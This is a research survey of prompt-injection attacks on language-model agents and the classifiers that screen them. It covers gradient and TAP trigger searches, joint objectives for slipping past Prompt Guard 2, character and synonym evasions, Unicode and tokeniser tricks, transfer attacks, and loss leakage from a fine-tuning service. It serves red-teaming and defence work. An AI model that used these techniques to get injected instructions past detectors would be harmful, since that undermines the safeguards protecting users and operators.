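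But TAP's lead depends on which model writes the triggers. The figures above are for GPT-5. When Hofer and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5-mini, TAP's ASR fell to 36.6% on single scenarios and to 10.7% across tasks, compared with GCG's 24.1% across tasks. GCG also matched or beat TAP across tasks in the workspace setting. These results are all for agents without a defence, which may respond to a confident-sounding pretext that a defended model has learned to ignore.

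Meta-SecAlign-8B is such a model, and the order reverses on it. Wang and colleagues found that TAP succeeded 82% of the time on MuSiQue, 80% on NarrativeQA and 38% on GovReport, while FlashRT reached 98%, 96% and 100%. The comparison somewhat favours FlashRT, because TAP used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, to write and judge the triggers, and stopped after 50 queries without improvement. The task of forcing a fixed wrong answer also suits FlashRT, which optimises the probability of fixed words. A stronger attacking model would probably narrow the gap, but nobody has shown that it would close it.

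Developers have other reasons to keep gradient tests. They already have the weights, as does anyone who downloads an open model. Gradient attacks also do not rely on another model that may refuse to write injections. Before Hofer and colleagues reworked their prompts, GPT-5-mini often refused, and 37% of the unsuccessful searches ended with an empty trigger. In a few cases it wrote a trigger that warned the target not to trust it.

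Gradient attacks also find strings that no language model would write, so they test a part of the defence that TAP does not. Wang and colleagues combined the two methods. They ran TAP first and, where it failed, passed its most promising trigger to FlashRT, which optimised extra tokens around it. The combination succeeded 98% of the time on all three datasets. On MuSiQue and NarrativeQA it took less than half the time of FlashRT alone, but on GovReport, where TAP usually failed, it took more than twice as long.

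## Attacks on detectors

Fine-tuning changes the model that the attacker wants to steer. A detector is a much smaller model placed in front of that one, which stays unchanged. The attacker therefore needs a single text that works against both models. The calendar invitation must be classified as harmless by the detector and still make the assistant send the greeting.

### How a detector labels text

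A detector of the BERT family works in four steps. A tokeniser tidies the text and cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An encoder, the main neural network, turns each token into a vector that depends on the tokens on both sides of it. A small final layer reduces these vectors to two numbers, z_harmless and z_injection, which give the score

s(x) = exp(z_injection) / (exp(z_harmless) + exp(z_injection)).

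The detector computes a score s(x), which estimates the probability that the text x is an injection. It then flags the text if s(x) reaches a threshold τ, often 0.5.

A detector's score is hard to interpret on its own, because the best threshold can change each time the detector is trained. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same detector five times from different random starts and chose the threshold for each copy that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms. These thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so an input scoring 0.6 would clearly trigger an alarm from one copy and pass another.

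Encoders also accept only a limited amount of text. Prompt Guard 2, the current version of Meta's detector, takes 512 tokens at a time. Its documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them all. A long document then passes only if every segment scores below the threshold.

### The joint objective

Write x_t for the outside text with the trigger t inserted. The attacker needs a trigger that meets two conditions at once:

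- s(x_t) < τ, so the detector lets the text through
- the protected model, given x_t, does what the attacker wants.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A birthday poem will pass the detector, and a blunt order to disregard the user may work on a weak model but is what the detector's makers trained it to catch. To search for a trigger that meets both, an attacker can minimise a combined loss like the one in Zhan and colleagues' multi-objective GCG,

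L(t) = −log P_model(y | x_t) − λ log P_detector(harmless | x_t),

where y is the answer the attacker wants the model to begin with and λ sets the weight of the second term. If λ is too small, the search produces triggers that the model follows but the detector flags. If it is too large, the search drifts towards text that passes because it no longer instructs anybody to do anything.

Wang and colleagues used this loss, with λ = 1, to run FlashRT against Llama-3.1-8B with Prompt Guard 2 screening its input. They cut each document into 300-word segments and rejected the whole document if the detector flagged any segment.

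The detector and the protected model use different tokenisers and may split the same text differently, so an attacker cannot simply add their gradients at each position. Zhan and colleagues alternated between the two models. Wang and colleagues used only the protected model's gradient to propose swaps, then calculated the full loss, with both terms, for each candidate. The detector therefore influenced which tokens the attack kept, but not which ones it tried. This probably weakens the attack only slightly, because random swaps work well in place of gradients.

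The table compares the results with those for the same model without a detector. Each figure is a share of 50 examples.

| Dataset | Handwritten trigger, no detector | Handwritten trigger, Prompt Guard 2 | FlashRT, no detector | FlashRT, Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32% | 0% | 94% | 92% |
| NarrativeQA | 60% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| GovReport | 6% | 0% | 100% | 74% |

The detector stopped every handwritten trigger, but about three-quarters or more of the optimised ones still worked. It also slowed the attack, FlashRT, which took 9 to 17 minutes per example without the detector and 26 to 38 minutes with it.

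Optimisation may not explain all of the difference. The handwritten trigger includes phrases telling the model to ignore what came before, which Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect. The fixed part of FlashRT's trigger only instructs the model to give a certain wrong answer, so it may have been harder to detect even before optimisation.

The joint objective also shows what a test of a detector alone leaves out. The attack succeeds with probability

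P(passes the detector) × P(model obeys, given that the text passed),

and a test without a protected model measures only the first factor. If 70% of triggers pass and the model obeys half of those, the attack success rate for the whole system is 35%. Shire and Kim deliberately count only evasion as success, on the grounds that what happens next depends on the model and the application. That is a fair way to compare detectors, but the result is an upper limit on how often the attack would work.

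### Six detectors under twenty attacks

Hackett and colleagues measured evasion in this sense on six detectors. They removed the jailbreaks from a public test set of 650 attacks, which left 476 prompt injections, and used a separate collection of 78 jailbreak prompts. Five of the detectors were Azure Prompt Shield, both versions of Protect AI's model, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, and Vijil's model, which is based on a newer encoder, ModernBERT. The sixth, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, looks only for jailbreaks and works differently. It converts the prompt into an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, and passes this to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Protect AI's second version was not built to detect jailbreaks, so Hackett and colleagues tested it only on injections.

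Their first group of attacks is twelve character-level changes, which a script applied to each prompt without any feedback from the detector. Four replace letters with digits, accented vowels, full-width forms or homoglyphs (characters that look almost the same, often from another alphabet). Three insert spaces, underlines or zero-width characters, which are invisible. Another three reverse the text, turn it upside down or delete letters at random. The last two hide the whole prompt in invisible Unicode tag characters or in variation selectors, the invisible codes that normally adjust an emoji's appearance.

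The second group consists of eight word-level attacks from TextAttack, an open-source library for testing text classifiers. They generally work in two steps.

1. **Rank the words.** The attack estimates how much each word influences the detector. One simple way is to delete a word w and see how far the score falls, I(w) = s(x) − s(x without w). A 20-word prompt needs about 20 queries for this.
2. **Replace them.** Starting with the most influential words, the attack tries replacements and uses the new scores to decide which to keep. It stops when the detector labels the prompt harmless or when it runs out of options.

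The methods differ mostly in how they replace words. TextFooler and PWWS use words of similar meaning. BERT-Attack and BAE get replacements from a language model trained to fill in missing words. DeepWordBug, TextBugger and an attack by Pruthi and others work largely by misspelling the chosen words, so they are "word-level" only in how they choose what to change. The eighth attack, by Alzantot and others, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful versions of a prompt.

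Both steps come from earlier work on evading text classifiers. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), which introduced DeepWordBug, scored the words in a text and altered a few characters in the highest-scoring ones. Ranking words is much harder against Azure Prompt Shield, because deleting a single word seldom changes its label. Hackett and colleagues also tried using another detector's ranking, which is a form of transfer attack.

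The results for prompt injections were as follows, with each ASR averaged over all the attacks in the group.

| Detector | Detected before any change | ASR, character-level | ASR, word-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 99.08% | 87.95% | 14.76% |
| Protect AI v1 | 38.31% | 77.32% | 95.18% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 58.92% | 71.98% | 62.91% |
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.85% | 70.44% | 2.76% |
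| Protect AI v2 | 84.15% | 20.26% | 67.87% |

Protect AI v2 does better than Meta's Prompt Guard against character changes but worse against word changes, so someone who tested only one kind of change would choose a detector based on that kind alone. Vijil's detector, like Meta's, is weak against character changes and fairly strong against word changes. Hackett and colleagues attribute such differences to each detector's training data and to how its tokeniser handles unusual text.

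A detector that flags a lot of text is hard to fool with synonyms, which may help explain Meta's 2.76%. According to Meta, the first Prompt Guard caught only 21.2% of attacks on a private jailbreak benchmark when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless text. Its near-perfect detection at the normal threshold may therefore have come with many false alarms.

Some prompts passed the detectors without any change, so the ASRs need to be read alongside the detection figures. Protect AI v1, against which the ASR was 77%, had missed 62% of the attacks before anybody altered them. One figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, because the detection percentages probably include the jailbreaks that Hackett and colleagues later removed. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 650 but not out of 476 (58.92%, for example, is 383 of 650). If they do include the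 174 removed prompts, then even if the detectors missed all of those, Protect AI v1 missed at least 227 of the remaining 476 (48%) and Azure at least 93 (20%). A large part of the ASR for Protect AI v1 and a smaller part of Azure's may therefore come from prompts that passed unaltered. Meta's detector missed only one prompt in 650, so almost all of its 70.44% is due to the character changes.

On jailbreaks, the comparison is simpler because the detection figures fit the same 78 prompts.

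| Detector | Detected before any change | ASR, character-level | ASR, word-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 100% | 91.67% | 35.58% |
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 100% | 73.08% | 12.66% |
| NeMo Guard | 87.17% | 72.54% | 65.22% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 89.74% | 60.15% | 12.98% |
| Protect AI v1 | 98.71% | 51.39% | 24.36% |

Azure missed about 10% of the jailbreaks even without the word-level attacks, so the attacks added less than three percentage points. Hackett and colleagues suggest that changing a few words matters less in jailbreaks because they are longer and more complicated than injections. The results for Azure and Protect AI v1 fit that explanation, but against Vijil's and Meta's detectors the word-level attacks worked better on jailbreaks than on injections.

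These averages understate the risk from an attacker who can choose the best method. Hiding the prompt in an emoji had an ASR of 100% on both sets, while deleting random letters had an ASR of 27% on injections and 8% on jailbreaks. Swapping letters for digits, which anyone can do by hand, reached 81% and 95%. Protect AI v2 resisted most of the character changes and failed badly only against the two that hide the whole prompt. Of the word-level attacks, BERT-Attack had the highest ASR on injections, at 58%, but only 24% on jailbreaks. TextFooler was more consistent, at 46% and 48%.

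The study's main weakness is its limited testing of the second half of the joint objective, that altered prompts still work. Hackett and colleagues placed the detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini and did some checks of this, but they acknowledge that it needs more rigorous measurement. Two of their successful evasions show why. In one, BERT-Attack replaced "sensitive" with "specific" in a request for a patient's information, which makes the request less harmful as well as less suspicious. In the other, PWWS changed "demand" to "postulate", leaving a sentence that hardly makes sense.

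The same doubt applies to emoji smuggling. The detector's small vocabulary may have had no useful tokens for the hidden characters. In that case, its input was effectively a single emoji, and labelling it harmless was reasonable. The attack is dangerous only if the protected model decodes the hidden text and follows it, and an evasion rate of 100% does not measure how often that happens.

### Text that only the model can read

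When character changes work, it is because the protected model can interpret text that the detector can't. *SoK* (2026), a survey that classifies injection techniques, explains obfuscation this way, noting that detectors often handle only plain text, mostly in English, while the protected model can translate, decode or reassemble what it receives. The survey's examples include techniques that are not among Hackett and colleagues' twelve changes, such as switching languages mid-text and adding self-contradictory statements to disrupt the model's judgement.

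Upgrading the protected model can therefore make this problem worse, because a better model can read more disguised prompts while the detector stays the same. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) took a prompt that Prompt Guard 2 rated 99.7% likely to be an attack, shortened it and put hyphens inside the key words. Prompt Guard 2 rated the result 98.9% likely to be harmless, but OpenAI's o3, a far larger model, could still make out the words. Chester expected developers to put such a detector in front of smaller models that might not understand the broken words, so he looked for ordinary text that would confuse only the detector.

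He found it in the tokeniser. Before Prompt Guard 2 splits a text into tokens, it removes every space. It then uses a method called Unigram, in which each token u in the vocabulary has a probability p(u), and chooses the split u₁, …, uₖ of the remaining letters that maximises

log p(u₁) + log p(u₂) + … + log p(uₖ).

This usually recovers the original words, but not always. Without spaces, "no table" and "notable" are the same string, so the tokeniser gives both the same reading. An attacker can exploit this by placing a harmless word just before one that would reveal the attack. The tokeniser then joins the last letters of the first word to the opening letters of the second, and the encoder never receives the revealing word.

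The models the detector protects mostly don't share this problem. Chester looked at recent versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek, which all use byte-pair encoding. This method divides the text at word boundaries, then builds tokens within each piece by merging common pairs of characters, so the inserted word stays separate and the sentence keeps its meaning. Prompt Guard 2 labelled one of his altered prompts harmless, with a score of 82%, and Qwen 2.5 still followed it. A short program found suitable words to insert by trying every entry in the detector's vocabulary. Chester reports examples but no success rate, and says he has no recipe for prompts that every protected model will accept and understand.

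Meta had changed this tokeniser to resist attacks that insert spaces or break words into fragments, since the first Prompt Guard was vulnerable to both. Removing all the spaces is presumably part of the fix. It stops an attacker from hiding a word by spacing out its letters, but it also lets neighbouring words run together.

The weakness affects more than one detector. The TokenBreak attack also alters words so that a protective classifier splits them badly and mislabels the text, while the model or person receiving it still understands it. Each model family has its own tokeniser, so an attacker who knows a detector's model family, which developers often publish, can predict whether the detector is vulnerable.

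### Reliance on trigger words

Splitting one or two words wrongly can change a detector's label because detectors rely heavily on a few words. It should matter much less to a detector that understands what a sentence asks for. Chester used a tool that estimates how much each token contributes to a label, and found that the tokens for "previous" and "instruction" accounted for much of Prompt Guard 2's decision. When he changed the text so that those tokens no longer appeared, the label changed too.

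Word-level attacks find such words automatically. Deleting any one word should only slightly lower the score of a detector that relies on the whole meaning of a prompt, and synonyms should hardly affect it. But if the score depends on two or three words, the ranking step will find them and the replacement step can remove them. Protect AI v1 was already poor at detecting attacks, which partly explains the 95% ASR against it, but Protect AI v2 detected 84% of the original attacks and still mislabelled 68% of the reworded ones.

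A detector learns to tell attacks from ordinary text by a few words because the attacks in its training data tend to repeat the same phrases. It will then do well on a test set drawn from the same sources, but it will also raise false alarms on harmless text that contains those words.

The text surrounding an injection can also mislead a detector. Shire and Kim trained a detector based on DistilBERT, a compact encoder, and tested it on attacks in several settings. It caught only 43.5% of the attacks in computer code but nearly all of those in the other settings. They used a fixed set of attacks and gave the attacker no feedback, so a real attacker might evade the detector without clever rewording, just by moving the injection from an email to a code comment.

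### Injections that need no disguise

All these methods assume that the original trigger looks suspicious. Many injections, like the request for a birthday greeting, look ordinary to a detector that does not also receive the user's request.

Meta ran into this problem when it designed the second Prompt Guard. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. Prompt Guard 2 flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, so it would not flag the greeting even if it worked perfectly. On this narrower task, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 97.5% of the attacks on Meta's jailbreak benchmark, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. Meta also tested it on AgentDojo with the threshold set so that utility fell by 3%, and reports that it prevented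 81.2% of attacks, compared with 22.2% for Protect AI's detector. Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation now advises developers to move to the new version, and Hackett and colleagues' figures for the old one should not be applied to it.

Other measurements of the new version vary with the kind of attack. *Prompt Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists a recall of 97% on prompts from Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. On a dataset from the company deepset, it lists an F1 score of only 0.24. F1 combines recall (the share of attacks caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and has a maximum of 1. Neither test used an adaptive attack.

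*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors on 105,000 samples and emphasises how well they work on datasets unlike their training data. Protect AI v2 caught 8% of the indirect injections and falsely flagged 4.2% of harmless text. A detector from deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless text, which makes it useless in practice. Hackett and colleagues had found that Protect AI v2 caught 84% of unaltered attacks, so the choice of test set affected its detection rate far more than most of the disguises did.

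A language model used as a detector has a better chance of understanding a request, but its results depend on how the developer words the prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested four versions of the prompt on the same data. The share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false alarms, to 93%, with 18.9% false alarms.

The same paper also proposes a detector that feeds the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text) to a simple classifier. It caught 68.2% of indirect injections with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, while the best usable version of the language-model detector caught 46%. If the protected model is also Llama-3.1-8B, the detector and the protected model share a tokeniser, and a disguised injection that the model can read should leave some trace in the activations. The detector would still need context, though, and an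 attacker with the weights could include the classifier in the joint objective without the problems that different tokenisers cause.

### Cleaning the text first

Developers can try to undo disguises before text reaches the detector, a step called normalisation. Some of this is straightforward. For example, *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing personal AI assistants, replaces control characters and removes zero-width characters and the codes that reverse the direction of text. It also marks lines that imitate a system or user message, so that the model treats them as quotations. The paper does not claim that this stops prompt injection in general.

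Standard Unicode normalisation turns full-width letters into ordinary ones but leaves a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a" unchanged, so homoglyphs need a separate table of lookalikes. Digits are harder to reverse because one digit can stand for more than one letter. In the scheme Hackett and colleagues used, a 4 can stand for "a" or "h" and a 1 for "i" or "l". The cleaning program must also avoid turning real numbers into letters. Cleaning can damage harmless text too, since Persian and Hindi use some of the zero-width characters that *enclawed* removes.

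*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper about attacks on AI agents that make payments, reports that its input scanner, with no added decoding step, detected instructions disguised with homoglyphs, zero-width characters, full-width letters or HTML codes, and instructions in six languages other than English. The scanner missed instructions in base64 or URL encoding and caught only some of those split across several fields. The paper recommends decoding base64 and URL-encoded text before scanning and joining the fragments of split instructions.

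An attacker can also put one encoding inside another, which the paper did not test. The paper suggests decoding such text repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning the result after every pass. This is sensible, but it works only for encodings the developer thought to include. A capable model may decode text written in a code the attacker made up and explained in the same message.

If the developer's cleaning step deletes anything from the text, both the detector and the protected model need the cleaned version. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in invisible tag characters, and the system removes these only from the detector's copy. The detector then receives harmless text, while the protected model still receives the hidden instruction.

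Even a perfect cleaner would help against only some of the attacks in these tests. It would make most of Hackett and colleagues' character changes ineffective, which would remove much of the 70% ASR against Meta's first detector. It would do little about the synonyms that defeated Protect AI v2, because they are correctly spelled, ordinary words, and it would have no effect on a polite request to email a birthday greeting.

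## Transfer attacks and what they show about detectors

Azure Prompt Shield returns only a label, which makes it hard for word-level attacks to rank words by importance. An attacker can instead study a detector that anyone can download and hope that Azure's has the same weaknesses. If this works, hiding a detector's scores gives less protection than a company might expect.

### What can transfer

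Researchers use the word "transfer" for at least four different things.

| What transfers | Preparation on the surrogate | Test on the target |
|---|---|---|
| A finished trigger | Write or optimise the text until it works | Submit the same text unchanged |
| A word ranking | Order the words of a prompt by their effect on the surrogate's score | Alter the words in that order |
| A tactic | Find a pretext that works, such as presenting the injected task as a step in the user's task | Write new triggers that use the pretext |
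| A trained attacker | Train a language model to write triggers that beat the surrogate | Freeze its weights and have it write new triggers |

In every strict transfer test, the tester chooses a surrogate before seeing any of the target's answers, prepares the attack on the surrogate, and tries the result on the target once per scenario. If the tester instead sends twenty versions of a prompt and counts a success whenever one gets through, the target's answers help select the attack, so the result measures search as well as transfer. Testing five surrogates and reporting only the best has a similar effect.

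The attack success rate (ASR) of a transferred attack, T, also means little without controls:

- U is the ASR of the unaltered prompt, so T − U is the total effect of the changes.
- R is the ASR of similar changes made without the surrogate's help, such as altering the words in a random order. T − R is the part of the effect that the surrogate contributed.
- D is the ASR of an attack made directly on the target. If D is also close to zero, a low T is no evidence that the surrogate was a bad choice, because the method may be unable to break that target at all.

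A trained attacker can be compared with the same language model before training, just as a ranking can be compared with a random one. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) included this control when reusing one trained attacker on six unfamiliar models. With ten tries per case, the trained attacker succeeded in 22% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, while its untrained version almost never did.

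### Word rankings from Protect AI's detector

Hackett and colleagues tested whether word rankings transfer from a surrogate detector, Protect AI v2, to a target, Azure Prompt Shield. Protect AI v2 returns confidence values, so they used it to rank the words in each prompt. They then ran their eight word-level attacks on Azure with these rankings and compared the results with those of the ordinary attacks, which had to rank words using only Azure's labels.

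They report percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of successful evasions among 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks.

| Attack | Injections, own ranking | Injections, borrowed ranking | Jailbreaks, own ranking | Jailbreaks, borrowed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 311 | 348 | 9 | 11 |
| Alzantot | 295 | 343 | 10 | 10 |
| TextFooler | 300 | 343 | 9 | 10 |
| PWWS | 292 | 341 | 12 | 15 |
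| BAE | 300 | 338 | 9 | 10 |
| TextBugger | 333 | 337 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepWordBug | 303 | 321 | 12 | 14 |
| Pruthi | 296 | 293 | 11 | 9 |

Seven of the eight attacks improved on injections, and the average gain over all eight was about six percentage points. BERT-Attack, which did best, went from 65.34% to 73.11%. Five attacks gained between 37 and 49 prompts each, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

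The jailbreak results are much weaker, although six of the eight attacks improved. TextBugger gained only three prompts out of 78, which appears as 33.33% because Hackett and colleagues list relative changes. PWWS reached the highest jailbreak success rate, rising from 15.38% to 19.23%, which is also a gain of three prompts. Azure had already missed eight of the 78 prompts in their unaltered form. If those eight are among the successes, PWWS fooled Azure on four further prompts with its own ranking and seven with the borrowed one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

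The injection results suggest that Azure's detector reacts to some of the same words as Protect AI's, but they don't show that a text prepared on one detector will evade the other. The attacks used the surrogate only to set the order in which they changed words. They still tested their rewordings on Azure and used its outputs to choose the next change.

The experiment also had no random word ranking for comparison. The ordinary attacks are a rough substitute, because they rank words using Azure's labels, which contain so little information that much of the ranking may be arbitrary. But almost any sensible ranking should beat an arbitrary one. For example, changing nouns and verbs before words like "the" and "of" would probably help against any text classifier. The gain could therefore come from knowing which words carry meaning rather than from a flaw the two detectors share. Hackett and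 colleagues say the mechanism is unclear, and they tested only one surrogate and one target.

An attacker doesn't have to care about the reason, because the surrogate is free to download and the extra evasions happen either way. But the ordinary attacks already evaded Azure's detector on about 64% of the injections, so it would have done badly even without transfer.

### Gradient suffixes since 2023

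Much of the early interest in transfer came from the 2023 paper by Zou, Wang and colleagues that introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They optimised suffixes on small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and reported that the same suffixes jailbroke GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) described such an attack as transferring across ChatGPT, Llama, PaLM, Bard and Claude, and called the reason an open problem. It hypothesised that an optimised trigger lies close to meaningful text on the attacker's topic in the model's internal representation, so the model may process apparent gibberish much as it would a real sentence. If different models arrange meanings in similar ways, this could explain why a trigger sometimes works on more than one of them.

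Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They used the same three groups of surrogates as Zou and colleagues, optimised three suffixes on each group, and measured how often each suffix made a model comply with 25 harmful requests. Their measure subtracts U, the compliance rate without the suffix, so that compliance the suffix didn't cause is not counted as a success. They set negative differences to zero, which may slightly exaggerate transfer.

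The suffixes worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, and failed on many others. Their average effect was zero on Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, all of which had received safety training by preference optimisation. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but found little transfer to GPT-4. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations, which may be why it was a good surrogate for GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues draw few conclusions from either GPT model because the company that runs a closed model may also have blocked known suffixes or added filters without announcing it.

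When Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes directly on Llama2-13B-Chat, its compliance rose by only four percentage points on average, so a suffix transferred from another model could hardly have done well there. This result needs the same caution as SecAlign's, because plain GCG may have missed weaknesses here too. Meade and colleagues say only that GCG does not reliably find transferable triggers, and do not claim that none exist.

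These attacks were jailbreaks, and making a model break a safety rule is a different task from making it follow an instruction in a document. But the experiment shows how much a claim of transfer depends on the choice of targets. Testing only Vicuna's close relatives and GPT-3.5 would have made the attacks appear to transfer far better.

### Fun-tuning

An attacker who cannot rely on a surrogate may look for a better signal from the target. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) obtained one from Gemini models through Google's fine-tuning service. A customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and the service reports the training loss, a measure of how far the model is from producing each output. For an input x and output y, this loss should roughly follow −log P(y | x), the quantity GCG tries to minimise.

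The attacker sets the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to almost zero, so the service reports losses for what is in effect the original model. The attack worked with learning rates between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁵. The service also shuffles the training examples, so Labunets and colleagues designed a training set that let them work out approximately which loss belonged to which input.

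The attack adds 20 tokens before and 20 after a handwritten injection, and each round uses two fine-tuning jobs.

1. The attacker tries 25 random tokens at each of the 40 positions and finds the position with the lowest average loss.
2. The attacker tries 1,000 random tokens at that position and keeps the best, or makes no change if none improves on the current text.

Forty-five rounds need 90 fine-tuning jobs, which took about 15 hours per example on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google did not charge for fine-tuning, so the whole set of attacks cost less than ten dollars.

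Labunets and colleagues tested 40 indirect injections from Meta's Purple Llama benchmark. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an answer that drew attention to the injected instruction counted as a failed attack. In a control, the attack received random numbers instead of the real losses. The table shows the average attack success rate, first on the model used to prepare the triggers and then on other Gemini models.

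| Prepared on | Tested on | Unaltered injection | Random losses | Real losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

The real losses added about 21 percentage points on the models where the attack ran, so the fine-tuning service did leak useful information. Most of that advantage disappeared in transfer. On 2.0 Flash, the triggers from 1.5 Flash gained 41 points over the unaltered injections, but the random control gained 37.5, and the 3.5-point difference is within the variation between runs.

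Random losses helped partly because the attack tested its trigger after every round and kept the most successful one, so even the random version chose from 45 attempts. Also, for 15 of the 40 examples, both versions started with a phrase telling the model to follow a new instruction, which the unaltered injection lacked. Labunets and colleagues also suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may be better at following instructions, including injected ones.

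In April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate and required batches of at least four examples, so that an attacker could no longer match a loss to a single input. Labunets and colleagues object that such limits also make the service less useful to honest developers, who sometimes need small learning rates. The wider problem is that a company can keep a model's weights private while another of its products gives outsiders something close to score access.

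### Tailored triggers and general tactics

Wallace and colleagues tested transfer between defended models while developing GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker. They trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, then tested the triggers that had worked on each defender against the other eight. The triggers did not always transfer.

They had hoped for this result. When they trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow range of attacks, so they added more defenders to make it look for each one's particular weaknesses. The test therefore used triggers from an attacker that had learned to specialise, and ordinary triggers might transfer better. The result still shows that triggers gathered on one model can be a poor test of another, even if the collection is large and every trigger worked on the first model.

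Tactics seem to last longer than individual triggers. One of GPT-Red's planted texts imitates the defender's own chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it acts, so that the defender treats the attacker's instruction as a decision it has already made. Wallace and colleagues report that attacks in this style work reliably on a wide range of models. A developer who retrains a model on last month's triggers may therefore stop those triggers but not new ones that use the same tactic.

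They also replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT versions that it had not trained against. The attacks succeeded much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. Transfer therefore depends on the target's robustness as well as its similarity to the surrogate, and results on an old model can overstate the danger to a new one.

### Why detectors might share weaknesses

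If word rankings transfer between detectors, the obvious explanations are that the detectors share an encoder, share training data or rely on the same trigger words. Hackett and colleagues tested none of these explanations, but other results are relevant to each.

A shared encoder usually means a shared tokeniser, so an attacker can reasonably expect tokeniser tricks such as Chester's to transfer within a model family. The evidence that other attacks transfer this way is weaker. Protect AI built both versions of its detector on the same encoder, DeBERTa-v3-base, yet character changes fooled the first far more often than the second. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports a clearer difference between two detectors that use this encoder. Protect AI v2 missed most indirect injections, while deepset's detector flagged nearly every attack and most harmless text as well.

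Two detectors with the same encoder can thus make opposite mistakes. They could still rank texts in a similar order but use different thresholds for flagging them as suspicious, in which case a rewording that lowered one detector's score would probably lower the other's too. The comparison used each detector's standard threshold, so it cannot show whether their rankings are similar.

Chester's experiments support the trigger-word explanation for a single detector, since removing two suspicious tokens changed the label it gave. The borrowed rankings are also consistent with this explanation. But neither experiment directly compared the rankings of two detectors. A researcher could do that by taking two detectors that both return scores and measuring how far they agree about the most important words in the same prompts. A classifier trained for an unrelated purpose could serve as the control.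 If the detectors agreed with each other no more than with the control, the trigger words would not be a weakness specific to detectors.

Shared training data is harder to assess because vendors don't always publish what they used. Researchers have instead tested how much a detector depends on its training datasets.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by a researcher at the security company Zenity, compares two ways of testing its detectors, which classify text by a language model's internal activations. In the usual test, cross-validation, the training and test samples differ but come from the same 17 collections. In the harder test, the researcher trains a detector on 16 collections, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each collection.

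The results use AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Model supplying the activations | AUC, usual test | AUC, collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

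All four detectors look close to perfect in the usual test. The other column is a better guide to how a detector will perform on emails or tool outputs from a source that was not in its training data. In that column, the Qwen classifiers rank the harmless text as more suspicious than the attack about one time in six.

One likely reason is that 11 of the 17 collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can label a sample correctly just by recognising the style of its collection. Collections are easy to recognise; a separate classifier using the same Llama activations identified a sample's collection 89% of the time. But the drop also appears on mixed collections. On one that is half attacks and half harmless text, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, although the two figures come from different samples of that collection.

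Nobody has yet shown that these stylistic shortcuts cause the drop. The paper identifies 14 influential features whose usefulness depended on particular collections, but deleting them changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated. Removing the parts of the activations that best identified the collection lowered accuracy by 1.75 points on average, while removing equally large random parts had almost no effect. The information that identifies an attack seems to overlap with the information that identifies its source, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

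The test also shows that classifiers trained on the same data can fail on different attacks. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the one based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The classifiers used a fixed threshold, which may account for part of the difference. Still, an attacker could not have learned how vulnerable the Qwen classifier was by studying the Llama one.

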